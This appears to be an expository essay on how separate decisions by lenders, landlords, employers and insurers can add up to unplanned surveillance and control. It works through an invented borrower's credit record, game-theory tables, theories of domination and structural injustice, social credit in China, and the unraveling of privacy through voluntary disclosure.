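# How separate decisions by institutions can add up to surveillance and control that no one designed

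## How separate decisions produce outcomes nobody chose

Banks, insurers, employers, landlords and government agencies gather information about people and use it to decide whom to lend to, insure, hire, house or investigate. They mostly decide separately, and each can usually give a decent reason for what it does. Together, their decisions can subject ordinary people to close monitoring or shut some of them out of much of economic life, though nobody planned either result. Economists and philosophers have studied such unplanned outcomes since the eighteenth century, mostly in markets, customs and cities. Their concepts apply to surveillance with little change.

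### One missed payment

Joan Petrie, an invented borrower in the United States, has a credit score of 740 and is repaying a student loan. She moves house, the bills go to her old address, and three months pass before she notices. The company that collects the loan reports it as 90 days past due to a credit bureau, a firm that keeps records of people's borrowing and sells reports on them. The New York Fed's *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025) found that, in data from 2016 to 2019, people who started between 720 and 759 lost 165 points on average after a first report of this kind. That would take Joan to about 575, well under 620, the top of the "subprime" range. The entry stays on her report for seven years, even if she pays the arrears the next day. Her drop would not be unusual. CBS News's *Student borrowers' credit scores are taking a hit* reports that 2.2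 million delinquent student borrowers lost more than 100 points in the first three months of 2025.

Federal law lets the bureau send that report to many organisations besides lenders. The CFPB's *Who can request to see my credit report?*, a page from the federal consumer finance regulator, lists landlords, insurers and agencies that decide on benefits or licences, as well as employers who have the person's written consent. So over the following year, a bank turns Joan down for a car loan because people who score 575 default more often than people who score 740. A landlord with six applicants for a flat picks one with a cleaner record. An employer filling a cash-handling job asks to see her report and hires somebody else. Her car insurer raises her premium.

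A late student loan can affect Joan's car insurance because insurers use a separate score, built from credit history, to estimate how likely a customer is to file a claim. NAIC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores*, a page from the association of US state insurance regulators, cites an estimate by FICO, the company that introduced these scores, that about 95 percent of car insurers and 85 percent of home insurers use them where states allow it. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group that considers the practice unfair, calculates that a low credit score costs the typical homeowner an extra $1,996 a year, which roughly doubles the premium. The employer's step is the least certain of the four, because some states restrict employers' use of credit history. New York became the eleventh in April 2026, as the lawyer Stephen Fuchs reports in *New York Is the Eleventh State to Restrict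 Employers' Use of Credit History*, so the story works only if Joan lives in one of the other states.

Here, "institution" means any organisation that makes decisions about people under its own rules. All four institutions in Joan's case acted in a locally rational way, meaning that each did what was best for itself, given its own aims and what it expected others to do. The landlord avoided some risk of unpaid rent, but it will not pay for Joan's longer commute from wherever she ends up, and the loan company bears none of the cost of the job she failed to get. Economists call such an effect an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone who had no part in it. An example of a benefit is that the next lender gets a warning from the loan company's report, though it paid nothing toward collecting the debt.

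### Why both lenders monitor

Externalities between institutions can leave those institutions worse off. Suppose two lenders, A and B, share a market, and each must decide whether to monitor its customers' accounts for signs of trouble. Each cell of the table lists A's profit first and B's second.

| | B does not monitor | B monitors |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not monitor** | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| **A monitors** | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

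These numbers assume that each lender earns 10 when neither monitors, and that monitoring costs a lender 3. If only one lender monitors, it identifies and drops customers heading for default, who then go to the other lender (an instance of adverse selection). This shifts 5 of profit from the lender that does not monitor to the one that does, so the lone monitor earns 10 − 3 + 5 = 12 and its rival earns 10 − 5 = 5. If both monitor, the shifts cancel out and each earns 10 − 3 = 7.

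If B does not monitor, A earns 12 by monitoring and 10 by not monitoring. If B monitors, A earns 7 by monitoring and 5 by not monitoring. A therefore earns 2 more by monitoring, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both monitor and earn 7 each, although each would earn 10 if neither did.

When both lenders monitor, they are in an equilibrium, a state in which no actor gains by changing its own behaviour alone. A lender that stopped monitoring would see its profit drop from 7 to 5. Both would earn 10 if neither monitored, but that is not an equilibrium, because either lender could raise its profit to 12 by starting. Even if both managers understand this, they cannot avoid the worse outcome without an enforceable agreement. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. It also underlies race dynamics, in which competitors give up safeguards for fear that rivals will do so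 first.

In this example, monitoring pays only if the profit it shifts (5) exceeds its cost (3). If it cost 6, neither lender would monitor.

### Three kinds of failure

People who worry about unplanned surveillance tend not to distinguish three situations that differ in who loses. In the one shown in the table, the institutions lose. Both lenders would sign an enforceable agreement to stop, and might even welcome a law that forced them to.

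If monitoring also prevents some defaults outright, and this is worth 4 to each lender, then each earns 10 − 3 + 4 = 11 when both monitor, which is more than 10. Any remaining harm falls on outsiders, here the customers who lose their privacy, or who lose a loan because of a meaningless pattern in their spending. Institutions in this position have no reason to seek an agreement and some reason to lobby against a law. The economist Paul De Grauwe, whose work a Cato Institute review discusses, describes markets in general as places where "the connection between individual and collective rationality can be severed". How to restore that connection depends a good deal on whether the people with the power to change things are also losing.

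The remaining situation is harder to see because no single step does noticeable harm. The economist Alfred Kahn described it in a 1966 essay, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". His example, which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells, was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. The train was slow and uncomfortable but ran in all weather, so people drove, flew or took the bus in good weather and counted on the train in bad. The line could not survive on bad-weather business and closed in May 1959, which dismayed the people who had stopped riding it.

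As a test, Kahn proposed asking what travellers would have pledged each year just to keep the service available. Suppose 1,000 people would each have given $20 a year for the assurance of a train in a snowstorm, and the line was losing $15,000 a year. The assurance would have been worth $20,000 a year, so the line would have been worth keeping even though ticket sales didn't cover its costs. But the railway could charge only for trips, and each traveller correctly reasoned that buying one more ticket would not save the line. Kahn wrote that a hundred people who each choose option x would not necessarily have voted for X, the large decision their choices add up to.

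These situations overlap. Each of Kahn's travellers slightly harmed the others, and lender A's monitoring costs lender B 5, so an economist could reasonably classify all three as externalities. Joan's year is also a mixture. Most of the harm falls on her, though she took no part in the decisions, but nobody considered the combined effect either. She might accept that a bank, a landlord, an employer and an insurer each have some reason to look at her record, and still think that the four together are a harsh penalty for one change of address. Her case was partly designed, since Congress wrote the list of permitted uses, but no one set the size of the combined penalty.

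### Invisible-hand explanations

The idea that social patterns can arise without anyone designing them is old. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Adam Smith gave the idea its lasting image, a merchant who seeks only his own gain but is led by an invisible hand to serve the public.

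The philosopher Robert Nozick (1994), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, borrowed Smith's phrase for explanations that show how a pattern that looks designed arises among people who have no such pattern in mind. His best-known example was the state, which he argued could grow out of competing private protection firms without anyone intending to found one. He distinguished two kinds of process. In a filtering process, something eliminates whatever does not fit. In an equilibrium process, each part adjusts to its surroundings, which changes the surroundings of its neighbours, and the combined adjustments produce the pattern. He added that one group's adjustments may form the filter that another group faces. This is close to Joan's situation, since lenders and landlords settle on cut-offs partly by watching one another, and she then has to get past those cut-offs.

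The opposite of an invisible-hand explanation is what Nozick called a hidden-hand explanation, which traces events that look accidental or unrelated to somebody's intention, with conspiracy theories as the extreme case. Both kinds of explanation can apply to the same thing at different times. Nozick sketched how a ruling class might form without anyone aiming at it, as wealthy parents choose schools where their children will meet other wealthy children, who later marry, hire and sit on boards with one another. Its members may then maintain it deliberately. A monitoring system that began innocently could also come to be maintained deliberately, in which case we could infer little about who is keeping it going from evidence that nobody planned it.

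An unplanned origin does not show that a pattern deserves to survive. In *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason*, Edna Ullmann-Margalit (1997) distinguished aggregative explanations, which describe how many individual actions add up to a pattern, from evolutionary explanations, which describe why a pattern lasts, typically because it serves some purpose well enough to outlive its competitors. She argued that conservatives who invoke the invisible hand against social planners rely on confusing the two. Even if nobody designed a practice, the claim that it contains wisdom planners would destroy needs separate evidence. Nozick made a compatible point when he called the invisible-hand notion "descriptive, not normative".

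### Schelling's model of segregation

*Dynamic Models of Segregation*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1971), is the standard demonstration that mild preferences can produce an extreme pattern. In the simplest version, Schelling wrote down 35 stars and 35 zeros in a random line, with stars for members of one group and zeros for members of the other. Each person wants at least half of their eight nearest neighbours, four on each side, to be from their own group. Nobody objects to the other group as such, and everyone is content with an even mix.

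In the random line, 26 people were dissatisfied. Schelling went from left to right, moving each to the nearest spot that met the demand. Every move changed other people's neighbourhoods, so some who had been dissatisfied no longer needed to move and some who had been satisfied now did. There were eight newly dissatisfied people after the first round and none after the second.

By then the line had sorted into six solid blocks averaging about 12 people. Everyone had asked for 50 percent of their neighbours to be from their own group, but the average had reached 81.5 percent, and 30 of the 70 people had no neighbour from the other group at all. A line of alternating stars and zeros would also have satisfied everyone. The moves did not produce one because each person who joined a cluster made it more attractive to similar people and less attractive to the others.

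Schelling got much the same result on a board of 208 squares with 138 counters representing people, where a neighbourhood meant the eight surrounding squares. The share of like neighbours rose from about half to between 80 and 83 percent, and the share of people with no neighbour from the other group rose from about 10 percent to 40. When the same counters were moved in a different order, two-thirds ended up with no neighbour from the other group. Segregation was slight when people wanted only about a third of their neighbours to be like them, but it climbed fast as that demand rose from 35 to 50 percent.

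The segregated pattern is also stable, even if many people would like to live in a mixed area, since "somebody has to move first and nobody will". Schelling did not think such patterns permanent, and noted that a simple device can sometimes shift everyone at once, as when the clocks change for daylight saving. An observer cannot infer people's motives from the pattern. Someone looking at the finished board would probably infer, wrongly, that the groups were strongly hostile to each other. By the same reasoning, if people with a bad record cannot rent anywhere in a city, that is poor evidence that any landlord wanted this outcome.

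A segregated housing pattern is poor evidence of whether any landlord intended it. Schelling's model proves that such a pattern can arise from individual preferences, but not that any given pattern did. Schelling set aside organised discrimination and economic sorting, and allowed that individual preference might rank third behind them in importance. In his notebook page *The Schelling Model* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls the model extremely beautiful but thinks it has nothing at all to do with how racial segregation came about in America.

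### The same logic at its best

Unplanned outcomes can also be very good, and prices are the usual example. When frost ruins part of a coffee crop, sellers charge more for what they have left. People who care least about coffee buy less of it, and growers elsewhere plant more. The coffee goes roughly to the people who will pay the most for it, though nobody was trying to ration it. Nozick regarded markets in the West as themselves largely unplanned, the result of people extending one particular trade after another. Credit records also have an unplanned benefit, because lenders who can check a stranger's history can take the risk of lending to them.

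The buyer who takes the last bag of coffee pays a price that reflects how much others wanted it, but the landlord who refuses Joan a flat pays nothing for the trouble this causes her, so that trouble doesn't influence the decision.

### What AI changes

Artificial intelligence affects this reasoning mainly by making monitoring cheap. Banks, phones and cameras have long produced more records than anyone could afford to read. Suppose an employee paid $30 an hour needs an hour to review one customer's transactions properly. A lender with 100,000 customers would spend $3 million to review each of them once a year, so it would review only the few for whom a review might prevent more than $30 of losses. If software can do each review for 30 cents, reviewing everyone costs $30,000, and almost every customer becomes worth monitoring. The software can also score customers and recommend refusing them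 or charging a higher rate. Its judgements may be bad, but if the errors mainly harm customers, the lender has limited reason to care.

In the two-lender example, whether the lenders monitor their customers depends on what monitoring costs. When it costs 6, neither lender monitors and each earns 10. When it costs 3, both monitor and each earns 7. As the cost falls toward zero, both keep monitoring and their profits rise back toward 10, while a lender that stopped alone would still earn only 5. The lenders then have little financial reason to object to the outcome, even though all of their customers are monitored.

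## Whether there can be control without a controller

Even when both lenders monitor every account, it is not obvious that anyone controls the borrowers. Neither lender wants anything from them except repayment. Control seems to need a controller, much as a theft needs a thief. If so, Joan Petrie, who lost a car loan, a flat and a job after missing student loan payments, had bad luck with several organisations in one year, and it is misleading to say that anything controls her.

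### Control as steering toward a goal

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make this objection precise in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* by defining control as the ability to set goals that are achievable but not certain to come about anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen whatever anyone did. Under this definition, a controller also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and parts whose own goals fit the overall goal.

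Their account allows many kinds of controller, including corporations and even research communities with no head and no clear membership. One example is Bourbaki, a group of mathematicians who began publishing under a single invented name in the 1930s and set out to put modern mathematics on a rigorous footing. But Bourbaki's members shared an aim, and Joan's bank, landlord, employer and insurer do not. The argument against unplanned control is that controlling people means steering them toward a goal, which only something that holds a goal can do. The four institutions together hold no goal, so by this argument they do not jointly control anybody, though each controls something smaller, as the bank controls who borrows its money.

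The best reply grants that nobody is directing the system but argues that much of what makes up control is still there. Together, the institutions form most of a feedback loop. The loan company records a missed payment, a scoring formula turns it into a number, and a landlord acts on the number. A mountain also limits where people can go, but unlike a credit record, it does not respond to what they do. Borrowers who understand this pay the lender before the dentist and keep old credit cards they don't need. Their behaviour shifts in a consistent direction, much as it would if someone were directing it.

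Joan has also lost control as Chin and colleagues define it. A year earlier, she could decide to move closer to work and count on being able to do it. Chin and colleagues stress that people, including humanity as a whole, can lose control without AI systems gaining it. Joan's case is similar, since the ability she lost did not pass to her landlord.

Here, emergent control means effective constraint on what people can do that arises from many institutions' separate decisions and that none of them designed. Engineers use "control" more strictly, but replacing the word with "constraint" would not change any factual claim here. Whether people in Joan's position have the same complaint as people who live under somebody else's power is a related dispute, and it is about more than wording.

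### Domination as another agent's unchecked power

The philosopher Philip Pettit has spent decades studying what is wrong with domination, or living under somebody else's power. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he holds that one agent dominates another's choice if it can interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it with a different one (by attaching a penalty, for example), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these.

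For Pettit, the power to interfere with someone is enough for control, even if nobody uses it. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time, so that she speaks freely only by permission. Such power becomes serious when it reaches what he calls the basic liberties, including moving house, entering contracts and managing one's own affairs. People who are secure in these liberties can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them.

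On Pettit's view, a system cannot dominate anyone, because being dominated means depending on another's will, and only agents have wills. A set of institutions that do not coordinate is not an agent, so it cannot dominate anyone, however badly its members' decisions combine. In an earlier book, Pettit wrote that a dominating party "cannot just be a system or network or whatever". His 2026 paper adds that a dominator must know it has the power to interfere. Joan's institutions would not meet that condition either, since none of them knows what the others will decide.

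Requiring an organised agent avoids a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls "cheap domination". For any person, there is always some group of others who could stop them from doing what they want if they all chose to. The students in a lecture hall, for example, could drive the professor out. If that possibility alone counted as domination, everyone would dominate everyone, and nobody would have grounds for complaint.

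Some of Pettit's allies relax the requirement a little. The political theorist Frank Lovett also counts what he calls a latent team, people who have made no agreement but can rely on one another to join in. A homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet faces a latent team, because any diner who objects to him can expect the staff and other diners to help. Landlords who pass round the names of bad tenants might be a latent team too, but landlords who each buy the same credit report are not, because none of them needs or expects help from the rest.

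### Structural injustice

The political theorist Iris Marion Young approached such cases from the perspective of the person harmed. *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young, 2003) describes Sandy, a single mother who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping mall. A developer buys her building to convert it into condominiums. Flats near her job are too expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She finds a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive away and spends her savings on the down payment for a car. The landlord then asks for three months' rent as a deposit, as most landlords there do. Sandy can't pay it and faces homelessness.

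Young argues that Sandy suffers an injustice although no one in particular wronged her. Through no fault of her own, she lacks something as basic as decent housing she can afford. A shortage of such housing is a predictable result of how markets, planners and lenders normally operate, so her situation isn't just bad luck. But it is caused by the ordinary actions of a great many people, few of whom could trace how their own actions affected her. Young calls this kind of harm a structural injustice.

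An opponent can accept Young's whole story and still deny that it shows an injustice. When a bakery fails because a better one opens across the road, the cause is also social and the result also predictable, but few people would call it unjust. Young needs a further premise about what a society owes its members, such as that a rich country owes them secure housing. She acknowledged that some people would contest this judgement, but assumed it for the rest of the lecture to get to her main subject, responsibility.

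Institutions shut Joan out because of a record of what she did, whereas the housing shortage would have existed however Sandy behaved and even if nobody knew anything about her. Structural injustice is therefore the broader idea, because it includes outcomes that involve no monitoring. Even when a system does monitor people, calling the result structural injustice does not settle whether the system also directs how they live.

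### Domination without a dominator

Others have tried to extend Pettit's concept. Nineteenth-century American labour activists argued that workers with no land or tools must work for somebody, and that whoever hires them will be their master. Before such a worker takes a job, no particular employer has power over him, but he already cannot avoid having a master. So part of his unfreedom must come from how society distributes property. Hasan (2021), in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, makes the general claim that the institution of slavery dominates the slave and labour law dominates the worker.

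*Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* attributes to Pettit and Lovett the claim that they can explain how social structures give some agents arbitrary power over others without a separate concept of structural domination. On this view, the agents dominate, and the structure only gives them the power to do so. This works well once the worker has a boss, but less well for Joan, because no single landlord or bank has much power over her. If only one of them turned her down, she could go elsewhere.

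Jaarte's *Capital Flight and Domination by Diffuse Collectives* has an example that fits her better. Alice and Andy own chemical plants on opposite banks of a river, upstream of a fisherman, Bart. Waste from either plant alone would not hurt the fish, but waste from both would form a poison. Without coordinating, and perhaps without knowing of each other, each tells Bart that they will dump their waste unless he pays $1,000 a month for its disposal. Bart has no legal remedy, so he pays one of them. Neither alone could have forced him to pay, since the fish would have been safe without the other's waste.

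Jaarte argues that anyone who objects to domination should also object to Bart's situation. Pettit objects to domination because it denies people the standing of free persons who can look others in the eye. Bart loses that standing because his living depends on people he cannot hold to account. If Alice and Andy merged into one firm, Pettit would call its power over Bart domination, yet Bart would face the same choice as before. Domination also does not require a blameworthy dominator. A gentle giant living near an unprotected village dominates it just by being able to crush it.

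Jaarte adds restrictions so that "domination" does not apply too broadly. The members of the group must be disposed to behave in the harmful way, so students who merely could gang up on their professor do not dominate him. The victim must also be unable to make enough of the members take his interests into account, and must lack similar power over them, so equal mutual dependence is not domination.

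Jaarte's restriction to actual dispositions gives up, for groups of this kind, Pettit's distinctive insight that power can be objectionable even when nobody uses it. Jaarte accepts this, and tells doubters that they may call the result "quasi-domination" if they prefer. The comparison with a merged firm also overlooks some differences. As separate owners, Alice and Andy compete for Bart's money, and he can pay whichever of them asks for less. A single owner could charge him nearly everything he earned from fishing, but would be easier to sue. Whether or not the harm is equal, Bart has no reasonable way to refuse in either case.

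The two lenders from the earlier example raise a different difficulty, because each monitored to avoid losing money. If competition forces institutions to act as they do, perhaps they dominate no one, since the market constrains everyone. Jaarte considers this objection in the case of investors who move their money out of a country that raises taxes. Jaarte replies that real markets usually leave firms more room than the objection assumes, and that a murderer is still a murderer even if somebody else would have killed the victim a second later. The first reply is better for lenders because one can check whether a lender makes enough profit to afford to stop monitoring or is too close to failure to do so.

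Joan is in roughly Bart's position. She needs only one landlord to accept her, just as he needs only one plant owner to relent. The refusals matter because nearly all the landlords and plant owners make the same decision.

### The panopticon and the surveillant assemblage

Philosophers of domination mostly ask who has power over whom. Scholars of surveillance have worked more on how watching people affects them, and for a long time their leading model had a single watcher at the centre. That model was the panopticon, a prison design promoted by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham in the late eighteenth century, in which a ring of cells surrounds a tower. An inspector in the tower can see into every cell, but the prisoners can't see whether he is looking. Since he might be, they have to behave all the time, and a few staff can keep hundreds in order.

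The French philosopher Michel Foucault made the panopticon famous in *Discipline and Punish* (1975). He used it as a model for schools, factories, barracks and hospitals, where people learn to police themselves. He also thought it hardly mattered who stood in the tower, since anyone could operate it. The panopticon is therefore only partly an example of control without a controller, because it needs no particular watcher but still needs an architect.

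The model explains why people change their behaviour when nobody is forcing them to, but it applies only to people who know that someone may be watching. Joan did not know about her missed payments, or who would see them, and her record hurt her anyway. Her situation also differs because Bentham's prisoners live in one building under one authority, while she deals with organisations that have little to do with one another.

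The sociologists Haggerty and Ericson argued in *The surveillant assemblage* (2000) that neither the panopticon nor George Orwell's Big Brother accurately describes how surveillance had come to operate. They took the word "assemblage" from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who used it for a collection of unlike parts that work together without forming a single organism. In their account, once-separate surveillance systems converge. These systems lift people out of their physical surroundings and break them down into streams of data, such as records of payments, journeys and purchases. Institutions then reassemble the streams into a "data double", a profile they can examine and act on.

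Joan's data double consists of a score of about 575 and an entry for a loan 90 days past due. It may omit the change of address that explains the entry. Lageson (2025), in *The artificially unintelligent data double*, describes such profiles as increasingly powerful yet fundamentally flawed. Abbey and Akbari, in *A Critique of Surveillant Assemblage*, stress that networks like these shape reality as well as reflecting it, and sometimes close off alternatives. If Joan's low score adds $80 a month to her insurance, and she then misses a credit card payment because she is $80 short, the score has helped cause the kind of missed payment it predicts.

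The idea of the assemblage explains how monitoring can be pervasive without a central watchtower. It explains less well why an institution would connect its records to another's, which takes something like the lenders' profit table. It also doesn't distinguish a profile that ruins someone's chances of renting a home from one that only changes the advertisements they see.

### A test for emergent control

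To tell heavy monitoring apart from control takes some kind of test. The rough one below is new here and comes from none of the writers discussed above. A system controls people to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. It covers most of life, including work, housing, money and movement.
2. The data has consequences, because somebody refuses, charges or punishes people on the strength of it.
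3. The consequences agree across institutions, so that someone whom one institution turns away can expect the same from the others.
4. Exit is costly, in that people who leave the system or never join it must give up something they can't easily do without.

If any condition fails badly, people can avoid the control. They can live mostly in the part of life that the system does not cover, ignore cameras whose footage nobody uses, go to another institution, or leave. The test does not cover intent, so a system that meets all four conditions is a case of emergent control only if nobody designed the overall constraint. Meeting the conditions also does not show that the constraint is bad, since some of what it restrains may be fraud or violence.

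| | Covers most of life | Has consequences | Institutions agree | Exit is costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village with gossip | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Town with one employer | If the company also owns the homes and shops | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Many independent lenders | No | Yes | No | No |
| Joan's credit record | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |

In a village of 200 people, the neighbours know who drinks, who pays their debts and who visits whom. The shopkeeper stops giving credit to a man with a bad reputation, the farmer hires someone else, and the church finds another warden. Their decisions match because they have all heard the same stories. Leaving would mean giving up his land and family. If a shop, a farm and a church count as institutions, this is emergent control, and it existed long before computers. AI Frontiers' *Opt-In Surveillance Is Approaching* (2026), a guest commentary,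 calls gossip the original social credit system and treats modern privacy as a side effect of cities and limited technology.

But villagers would also have known that Joan had moved house, and they watch one another. A shopkeeper who refuses credit also has a reputation to lose so, by Jaarte's rule about mutual dependence, a village of rough equals could control its members without dominating them. A stranger or an unmarried mother in the same village might still consider that control domination.

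A town with one employer meets every condition if the company also owns the houses and the shop, but the control is not emergent. The company is a single agent with power over nearly everything its workers need, like Pettit's employer on a larger scale. If other people own the houses and the shop, the company has direct power over workers only during working hours, though fear of dismissal may still affect what they say in the evening.

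The lenders, by contrast, have little control over borrowers if each judges applicants independently. Suppose ten lenders each refuse 60 percent of applicants like Joan. The chance that all ten refuse the same person is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 percent, so about 994 of every 1,000 applicants will find a loan somewhere. Borrowers have still lost a good deal of privacy, since every lender may be reading every transaction. If the lenders all bought the same score, their judgements would no longer be independent, and they would tend to refuse the same people.

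Joan's actual record falls in between. It clearly has consequences, and she can't easily escape it. No law requires anyone to have a FICO score, but AI Frontiers argues that opting out means losing access to housing, credit and employment. Institutions agree only partly in how they treat her, because a landlord with one applicant may well take her, and some states restrict employers' use of such records. Coverage is the weakest point, because a credit report does not record her friends, her opinions or where she drives. American credit reporting severely constrains people in several parts of life, but by this test it is not emergent control over life as a whole. It would come closer if institutions added other kinds of data to the record or found more uses for it.

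### Degrees of design

Design is also a matter of degree, with four levels worth distinguishing. At the lowest level, a system is undesigned. Everyone involved pursues their own ends, and nobody makes it their job to connect them, as in village gossip.

At the next level, a vendor plans the network and sells institutions connections to one another, but leaves them to decide how to use it. Credit bureaus are an example, as are firms that sell licence-plate cameras to police forces and let the forces search one another's records.

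Sometimes a state pays for, requires or rewards parts of the system without specifying what they should add up to. This is partly true in Joan's case, because Congress decided who may see her report. It is also partly true in Sandy's, because past planning decisions, as Young notes, fixed where the highways and rail lines went.

In a planned system, somebody specifies the overall result and has the power to bring it about, as the owner of a company town might. Emergent control excludes planned systems, but it can include systems that a vendor enabled or a state encouraged, as long as nobody chose the combined constraint.

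People can easily place a system too high on this scale because somebody always planned each part. Joan's landlord, for example, may have thought hard about which tenants to accept. The placement should depend on evidence that someone aimed at the combined result, such as a budget for it or a contract that requires it. Systems can also move up the scale, as when the members of Nozick's accidental ruling class start to defend their position on purpose. Design does not guarantee success, since a government can plan a system of control and fail to build it.

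### Social credit in China

According to AI Frontiers, the Chinese Communist Party's attempts at national social scoring have remained fragmented and crude, largely because analysing data on so many people is hard. China's social credit system is nonetheless known as the clearest case of planned control through data. In 2018 Mike Pence, then the US vice president, called it "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life", and many accounts describe a single national score for every citizen.

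If that is accurate, social credit ranks high on the scale of design and much lower on the test. The government wanted a national system, so the effort was at least partly planned. But separate schemes cannot track a person through most of life, and a citizen with a bad mark in one might have no trouble in another. The Chinese government also controls people through police and censorship, neither of which depends on a score.

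Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, launched Zhima Credit in 2015 as a private service that people could choose to join, though it is often confused with the government's system. It scores users, and those with high scores get advantages such as priority in loan approval and access to dating sites. The platform claims more than 700 million authenticated users. On the scale of design, this is a system that a vendor enabled, because Ant Group planned the score but a dating site that used it to screen members was making its own decision.

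On the test, Zhima's consequences were real but were mostly rewards, and its partners could agree about a user because they saw the same score. People who declined to join seemed to lose only the perks, but once hundreds of millions of people have a score, a lender or a dating site may wonder why someone doesn't.

The government later sidelined Zhima. AI Frontiers attributes this to the government's wish to control the infrastructure itself, and sees it as evidence that surveillance in China may continue to move toward mandatory, state-run systems. A single commentary is weak evidence of the government's motives, but if the explanation is right, officials thought a voluntary scoring scheme was worth taking over.

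## Why people disclose more than they would choose to together

Zhima Credit's users chose to be scored, and people often have good reason to share information that nobody demanded. If Joan Petrie shows a landlord three years of bank statements showing that she paid her rent on time every month, he may let the flat to her despite her missed loan payments. The next applicant, whose credit record is just like hers, then has to explain why he hasn't brought his own bank statements.

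Economists call this unraveling, a chain of voluntary disclosure in which staying silent comes to count against people. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the theory independently in 1981, mainly with sellers in mind. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, retells a standard example in which a seller offers a crate of up to 100 oranges that the buyer can't open before paying. The seller may keep quiet about the number but faces stiff penalties for lying. A seller with 100 oranges will say so, because buyers would pay a silent seller less. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 discloses the number too, and so on down to the seller with one.

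### Ten drivers and one insurer

Suppose ten drivers cost an insurer $100, $200 and so on up to $1,000 a year in claims. The insurer makes no profit and can't tell them apart, so it charges each the average, $550. It then offers a device that records how people drive. Anyone who installs the device pays exactly what they cost, and everyone else pays the average cost of the drivers without one.

The $100 driver installs the device and saves $450. The other nine cost $600 on average, so their premium rises by $50. The $200 driver can now save $400 by installing the device, and once she does, the premium for the remaining eight rises to $650. This continues until only the $1,000 driver is left, and she pays $1,000 whether she installs it or not. If disclosure has no downside for the drivers, the insurer learns what each of them costs without requiring anyone to install the device.

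Now suppose that each driver would pay $150 a year to avoid being watched. In each row of the table, all the drivers who are cheaper to insure have already disclosed.

| Driver's annual cost | Premium if silent | Premium plus lost privacy if disclosing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $550 | $250 | Disclose |
| $200 | $600 | $350 | Disclose |
| $300 | $650 | $450 | Disclose |
| $400 | $700 | $550 | Disclose |
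| $500 | $750 | $650 | Disclose |
| $600 | $800 | $750 | Disclose |
| $700 | $850 | $850 | Stay silent |

The $700 driver does equally well either way, so assume she stays silent. The three drivers above her would lose by disclosing. Six drivers therefore disclose, and four stay silent and pay $850 each.

The six pay $2,100 between them and the four pay $3,400, for the same $5,500 total as before. If the device doesn't change how anyone drives, it has only moved premiums from some drivers to others. The six have also each given up $150 worth of privacy, a total loss of $900, and the group as a whole gains nothing in return.

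The $500 driver used to pay $550. She now bears $650, counting her lost privacy, and would rather go back. She still installs the device voluntarily, because going without it would cost her $750. Only the three lowest-cost drivers come out ahead, and the $400 driver breaks even. The other six would vote to ban the device. Their loss is an externality, since the $450 that the first driver saved came from the other nine, who each paid $50 more.

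The old arrangement was arguably unfair, because the $100 driver paid $550 and so subsidised worse drivers. Peppet acknowledges that critics may think bad drivers have no right to hide their habits and free ride on safe ones. That may justify the new premiums, but getting to them costs the $900, and a fairer distribution may or may not be worth that much.

In *Transparency Aversion and Insurance Market Equilibria*, Gemmo, Browne and Gründl (2017) studied a more realistic market, where insurers compete and can offer different levels of cover. If safe customers had been subsidising risky ones, an insurance policy that requires disclosure benefits those who disclose at the expense of those who don't. But in some markets there is no such subsidy, because safe customers already choose policies with a large deductible that risky customers would refuse. Disclosure then lets some safe customers get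 full cover without making anyone worse off.

Gemmo and colleagues also point out that an insurer can't tell whether a silent customer is a bad risk or just values privacy. Suppose the $100 and $200 drivers in the example would refuse the device at any price, while the others still value their privacy at $150. The $300 and $400 drivers disclose as before. But the silent group now includes two very safe drivers, so its average cost is $600. The $500 driver would therefore lose by disclosing, and no one else discloses. Because two people refuse on principle, only two drivers disclose instead of six, and those who stay silent pay $600 instead of $850.

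### Why control over data does not prevent unraveling

Privacy law is mostly designed to give people control over their own data, through consent forms, property rights and limits on later use. Peppet argues that in an economy where people can easily prove things about themselves, "that control is itself the undoing of their privacy". For example, if a rental applicant can release her bank statements, a landlord can ask why she hasn't.

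One of his examples is Global Rainmakers, a company that was installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of León to control access to banks, buses and medical centres. At first only convicted criminals had to enrol, but the company expected others to volunteer because the system was convenient. One of its executives said that opting out "actually puts more of a flag on you" than joining. Another example is from a student whose classmate was telling employers in interviews that she didn't want children in the next five years. The student felt that she now had to say something similar, or employers would assume that she wanted children soon.

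According to Peppet, unraveling can stop before everyone discloses. It requires information that is easy to disclose and verify. The recipient also has to know that the person has the information, and has to treat silence as a bad sign. Social norms can also hinder it. Peppet thought that technology was removing most of these obstacles, and his main example was a device in a customer's car.

### Monitored driving in the United States

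Car insurance should be a favourable case for the theory, because a device can measure driving cheaply and drivers can't easily fake the result. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies the industry's first major monitoring programme. Its data cover more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016, and include the prices that competing insurers would have charged them. New customers could plug in a device that recorded, for up to six months, how far and how fast they drove, how hard they braked, and whether they drove at night. Those who joined got a small discount, and their later premiums depended on their driving score.

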